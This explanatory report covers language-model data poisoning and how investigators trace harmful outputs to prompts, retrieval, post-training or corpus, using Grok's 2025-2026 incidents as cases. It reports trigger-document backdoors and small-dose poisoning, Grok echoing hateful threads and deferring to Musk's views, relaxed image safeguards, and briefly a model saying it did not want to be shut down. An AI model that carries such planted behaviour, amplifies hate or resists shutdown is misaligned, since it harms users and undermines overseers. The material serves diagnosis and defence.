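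Developers can defend against planted comments by removing comment sections or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and checking for text that suddenly appears between crawls. Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast people post and look for repetitive comments. Rewriting the data with an AI model removes gibberish, but in Graf and colleagues' tests about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived. Removing comments wouldn't help with a corpus of social-media posts, because users write all of it, so a network's owner would have to rely more on its records of suspicious accounts.

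### Stage, dose and persistence

In all these experiments, a small share of the data had a large effect, but the effects began at different stages and did not last equally well:

| Data | Stage | Dose | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad code or advice | Fine-tuning | About 6,000 examples | A little good data suppressed it in ordinary tests, but familiar cues could bring it back |
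| Examples of good AI behaviour | Pre-training or later | About 1% of tokens throughout, or 500 million tokens near the end | Through fine-tuning and preference training |
| Documents with a trigger | Pre-training | 250 documents | Not tested after post-training |
| Comments favouring one rival | Pre-training | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Mostly gone after fine-tuning in the larger models |

A source's share of the whole corpus says little about these effects because most of the corpus concerns something else. A more useful measure is its share of the text about a particular situation, c:

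share in c = tokens from the source about c / all training tokens about c

Souly and colleagues' documents were 0.00016% of the largest corpus but practically all the text containing the trigger. Few web pages describe an AI that considers lying and decides against it, so Tice and colleagues' documents probably supplied much of the text on that subject. These shares suggest that a few hundred posts about a phrase or rumour found only on X could affect a model's answers on that subject more than millions of posts about football, which newspapers and other forums also cover. Timing matters too, since 6,000 examples can have a large effect in fine-tuning, when the model is training on little else.

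## Tracing a harmful output to its cause

A model's harmful output may come from its training data, as people often assume, or from a system prompt, a retrieved post or a badly designed reward. Each cause needs a different fix, and an investigator can tell them apart by changing one at a time. Grok is a useful case to practise on because xAI has published many of its prompts and several explanations of what went wrong.

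### Changing one thing at a time

The first step is to reproduce the output more than once, because software picks a model's words partly at random. Suppose a harmful answer appears in 5% of runs. If the investigator removes a suspected cause and sees no harmful answers in 20 runs, that proves little, because it would happen 36% of the time even if nothing had changed (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It takes 59 clean runs to get that probability below 5%. The investigator should also save the whole input, because developers edit prompts and retire models.

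The first possible cause to check is the system prompt, by running the same weights with a different prompt or with none. Outsiders can do this if the developer has published the prompt and sells the same model through an API, though the version in the app may differ in ways they can't see.

Even if the prompt is secret, outsiders can detect that something has changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, ask a model the same questions many times on two occasions, turn the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compare the averages. They then repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large. In a trial with Grok 4, the method was correct in all 50 comparisons, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without. New weights or a new search tool could also produce a positive result, so the method is only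 a test for prompt changes if the rest of the model stays the same.

The next cause to check is retrieval, which can be tested by switching search off. Many apps and APIs allow this. It is harder with the Grok bot on X, which reads the thread it is replying to. Only xAI can withhold the thread from the bot, but an outsider can ask the same question twice through the API, once with the thread pasted in and once without.

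If the output still appears in both tests, it comes from the weights, and the investigator turns to post-training. The next step is to put the same question to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the suspected stage. Anyone can download these checkpoints for Olmo 3, but only the developer has them for a closed model. A checkpoint from before fine-tuning won't reliably answer questions, so comparing the probability each version assigns to the harmful answer is fairer than comparing their replies.

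Pre-training comes last because its test, an ablation, is by far the most expensive. For a closed model, only the developer can run one.

The first two tests take minutes and the last can take months, which is the main reason for this order. But finding a cause early doesn't clear the later suspects, because the corpus may have made the prompt more dangerous. To measure that, a developer needs two models, one trained with the suspected source and one without, and has to run each with and without the instruction:

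extra effect of the source = (A − B) − (C − D)

Suppose one model is trained with the source and another without it, and both are tested with and without the instruction. With the instruction, the first model gives harmful answers 8% of the time and the second 3%. Without it, both do so 0.5% of the time. The instruction therefore raises the rate by 7.5 percentage points in the first model and 2.5 in the second. It triggers the behaviour in both, but training on the source has made its effect three times as large.

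### An instruction about South Africa

*Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Grok began telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about other subjects, such as the roster of the New York Knicks basketball team. xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt on 14 May without authorisation. According to IT-Online, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

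The symptoms independently support xAI's explanation. A search about the Knicks would return pages about basketball, so search results are unlikely to be the cause. A fault learned in training would be unlikely to appear overnight and disappear soon afterwards. A standing instruction applies to every conversation, whatever the subject, and stops having an effect as soon as someone deletes it.

xAI is the only source for the claim that the change was unauthorised. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company did not disclose how the model had been changed or who changed it. Grok's replies to users included the claim that its prompt instructed it to accept the white genocide story as real, but models can produce false accounts of their own instructions. Without the exact wording of the change, outsiders could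 not run the same weights with and without it.

In February, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin had already blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change that made Grok avoid sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Fortune (2025). After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, which let outsiders run tests of later incidents.

Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust. xAI did not at first say whether the prompt change had caused this, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Two harmful outputs in the same week can have different causes, so each needs its own test.

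### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 the Grok bot praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave users advice on breaking into a named man's home. Many people blamed an instruction that xAI had added to the published prompt two days earlier, which was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the instruction on the evening of 8 July.

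xAI later gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to Grok, and that they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI removed instructions to find out which ones mattered, a kind of ablation that changes the prompt instead of the training data. It blamed one instruction that told Grok it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, another that told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and a third that told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that together they made Grok favour engaging replies over its own values and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

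On this account, the harm occurred only because the model's input contained both hateful posts and an instruction to match them. The explanation is specific and fits the timing. It also covers more of the evidence than Musk's first remark that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", since Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users.

The published line about political incorrectness is a less likely cause on its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, found nearly the same line in the prompt for the new Grok 4 model on 11 July, after the bot's outburst had ended. This evidence is only suggestive, because Grok 4 was a different model.

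Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, also doubted that the deleted line was to blame. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said a change in training was a more likely explanation. But he spoke before xAI described the other instructions, so his doubts were about the wrong part of the prompt. He was still right that a model can mimic the worst people on the internet if their writing was in its pre-training data, and outsiders don't know what was in Grok's.

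Much of this account relies on xAI's own statements. Only the company can confirm that the old instructions were added by accident, and it gave no figures for its experiments. It also said that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of the full statement. That is plausible if it means that nobody had changed the weights, but the weights could still have mattered. Dubiński and colleagues found that a similar instruction was harmless in one version of GPT-4.1 but brought out hostility in another.

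xAI has not published a test of whether training on X posts made Grok more likely to imitate them. It lists X posts among its training sources, but hateful text is common elsewhere on the web, so Grok could have learned the style without them. xAI could test this by training versions of Grok with and without X posts, then giving each version the July threads with and without the three instructions.

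Outsiders could run an easier test by giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models. If those models echoed the hatred as often, X posts would not be needed to explain Grok's output. If only Grok did, X posts still might not be the cause, because Grok's post-training also differs from that of the other models.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had users scripted to sympathise with the Nazi period ask Grok 4.3 about Nazism through the API in July 2026. Grok condemned Nazism however hard they pressed. This different result through the API is consistent with the prompt having caused the outburst a year earlier, but xAI may also have changed the training in between.

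### Searches for Musk's opinions

In July 2025 people noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. When Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Space Daily reported that Grok checked polls and then Musk's posts when the news agency AFP tested it by asking whom it supported for mayor of New York. It did not look up his views for harmless questions, such as one about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

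Retrieval is clearly part of the cause, since the searches appeared in Grok's visible reasoning, but it is harder to explain why Grok chose to look for Musk. Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The weights, system prompt and tools were the same, so the difference probably came from asking Grok about itself. But Willison reported only single runs, and another user saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine".

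xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it knew xAI had made it and searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis". The line may have stopped the searches, but this doesn't mean that the prompt had caused them, since an instruction can suppress a habit that came from training.

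Nobody outside xAI can tell which stage of training taught Grok to treat Musk's views as its own. Snoswell suggests in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that training on X posts might explain it. Post-training that rewarded Grok for searching before it answered is at least as plausible an explanation. Asking the same questions with search off would show whether Grok leaned towards Musk's views without reading them, and testing earlier checkpoints would show when the habit began.

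xAI also disclosed an error caused entirely by retrieval. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found a popular joke about the July posts, and replied "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) describes the fix, an instruction not to trust web pages or X posts about Grok's identity. The bot's earlier output had become a source for its later answers. If xAI trained on pages that repeated the joke, the name could also reach the weights, and switching search off would no longer remove it.

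### Measured shifts in political answers

The clearest outside test of Grok's prompts came from the New York Times. Its reporters put 41 political questions from a research centre at the University of Chicago to Grok through the API, adding system prompts xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes what happened when Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose when given the prompt from May 2025, but with the prompt from 6 July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

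According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July the prompts had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. A version for businesses without those prompts gave more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics, but imprecisely. The method cannot detect changes in the weights, though, because it applies old prompts to whatever model the API offers.

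Timoneda's audit came closer to comparing weights. Timoneda ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, and scored any position Grok took on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
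| Strongly conservative | 0, in only two answers | 0.8 |

Both models usually refused to take a position. When they did take one, Grok 3 agreed with users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives. Timoneda's averages were 5.10 and 4.72 when refusals were scored as 5, which almost hid the change. The cause could be new post-training, a new corpus or hidden instructions in the API, and Timoneda does not claim to know which. Outsiders can't check, because xAI no longer offers Grok 3.

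What users said about themselves also affected Grok 4.3's answers. Its agreement with climate science averaged 9.6 out of 10 when users had revealed nothing about themselves, but 6.8 when they were strongly sceptical. An investigator who reads only Grok's answer could mistake agreement with one user for a fixed political lean.

Grok also stands out in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which scored six models' support for 107 proposals in Swedish politics on a scale from −2 to +2. Grok scored 1.55 on allowing the deportation of dual citizens, while the other five models averaged 0.68. It scored 1.07 on life sentences for teenagers, while the others averaged 0.36. Such scores depend partly on how researchers write the questions. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), one of Grok 4.3's scores on the war in Ukraine was 0.12 with questions written by an AI model and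 1.22 with questions built from a template.

None of these studies separates the effect of X posts from that of the rest of Grok's training. Post-training is still the better place to look first. A Business Insider investigation cited by Snoswell found that xAI told its human tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. Pre-training could also be the cause. According to Axios, Musk said in June 2025 that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on it. xAI has not shown whether it did so, or what the rewriting changed.

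### The sexualised images of 2026

Grok's sexualised images of real people are a separate case, because the main questions are about image filters and illegal material. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that xAI relaxed its safeguards on sexual content and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. It also reports that Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent talking to the chatbot. The newspaper relied on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI.

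Relaxed safeguards can explain the images Grok produced, even if its training data didn't change. A filter that blocks requests or finished pictures is software separate from the model, and removing it exposes an ability the model already had. Only xAI can test this explanation, by restoring the old filters and sending the same requests to the same weights.

*Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes further claims from lawsuits in three US states. A woman in Wisconsin and a group in Tennessee allege that Grok was used to make sexual images of them from school photographs. Users could have included the photographs in their requests, so the images would not show that xAI had trained on pictures of the plaintiffs.

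In the third suit, a proposed class action in California, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse. The plaintiff also alleges that xAI recycles Grok's abusive outputs as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, each generation of images could make the next easier to produce.

xAI denies responsibility in all three cases and says that users generated the depictions. That reply concerns who is to blame for the outputs, and leaves open what was in the training data. The outputs can't settle it either, because an image model can combine things it learned from separate, legal pictures. Nor can xAI's EU summary, which does not mention measures against child abuse material. Better evidence would be xAI's records of which outputs it reused, and a search of the training images by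 a body with legal authority to handle them.

### Searching an open corpus

When the training corpus is open, an investigator can look for the documents behind an answer. This is called data attribution, and the simplest method is to search the corpus for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's own models. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds.

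Liu and colleagues used it to check facts against pages the model had trained on, and to find the origin of phrases that seemed creative. One phrase in a model's Tolkien-style story also appeared in a piece of fan fiction. They warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. A matching phrase may be so common that the model would have produced it anyway, or the model may have learned the idea from thousands of paraphrases that an exact search can't find.

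The name "MechaHitler", which Grok called itself, comes from the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D, so it must appear on many gaming sites and forums. If xAI searched its corpus and found the name in an X post, that would not show that Grok had learned it from X, let alone that the post had made Grok antisemitic.

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. In simplified form:

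influence of document z ≈ gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here gₐ lists how each weight must change to make the answer more probable, and g_z does the same for the document. If these changes are in similar directions, learning the document also pushed the model towards the answer. H measures how strongly the rest of the training data holds each weight in place, and dividing by it reduces the importance of weights that are hard to move.

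Suppose a model has two weights, both lists are (2, 1), and H holds the first weight with a strength of 4 and the second with a strength of 1. The influence is (2 × 2)/4 + (1 × 1)/1 = 2. If the document's list were (−2, −1), the influence would be −2, meaning the document made the answer less likely.

A real model has so many weights that nobody can calculate H exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation to study Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In small models, the most influential training passages often just shared words with the answer, while in larger ones they were more often related to it by theme. When a model wrote that it did not want to be shut down, for example, passages about survival and AIs with humanlike feelings had a strong influence. The influence was usually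 spread over many passages, so no single document accounted for an answer.

These scores are still estimates. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the corpus, and their method covered only pre-training. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found that influence estimates for deep networks were often wrong when checked against actual retraining.

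Both methods are therefore most useful for choosing what to test. If they point to a group of documents, a researcher can remove the whole group, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. With Olmo 3, a researcher who suspects midtraining could start from a checkpoint saved before that stage and repeat only midtraining, which is much shorter than pretraining. Removing a single document would rarely change the answer, because similar ones would remain.

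### Which test for which symptom

The table lists where to start investigating common symptoms. A symptom may have more than one cause, so a positive test for one does not rule out the others.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same subject suddenly appears in unrelated answers | System prompt | Same weights with the previous prompt | Anyone with API access, if the prompts are public; otherwise the developer |
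| The bot copies the hostility of a thread | Retrieved posts combined with an instruction to match them | Remove the thread and the instruction separately | The developer; outsiders can approximate it through an API |
| Answers follow one person's recent views | Retrieval | Switch search off, then reword the question so that it isn't about the model | Most users |
| Flattery or a pet word spreads after an update, as with GPT-4o | Rewards in post-training | An earlier checkpoint, or a version trained without the suspected reward | The developer; anyone, if the checkpoints are public |
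| Misbehaviour returns only with a particular cue | Bad fine-tuning examples or planted documents | Vary the cue, then retrain without the suspected examples | Anyone can vary the cue; retraining needs the data |
| A political lean persists without a prompt or search | Post-training first, then pre-training | Compare checkpoints, then ablate the suspected source | The developer; anyone with enough computing power, if the model and data are open |
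| The model recites a long passage with search off | Memorised training text | Compare with the original, then search the corpus for copies | Anyone can compare; only those with the corpus can search it |
| The model makes illegal images | Missing filters, illegal training images or both | Restore the filters, and separately search the training images | The developer for filters; legally authorised bodies for the images |
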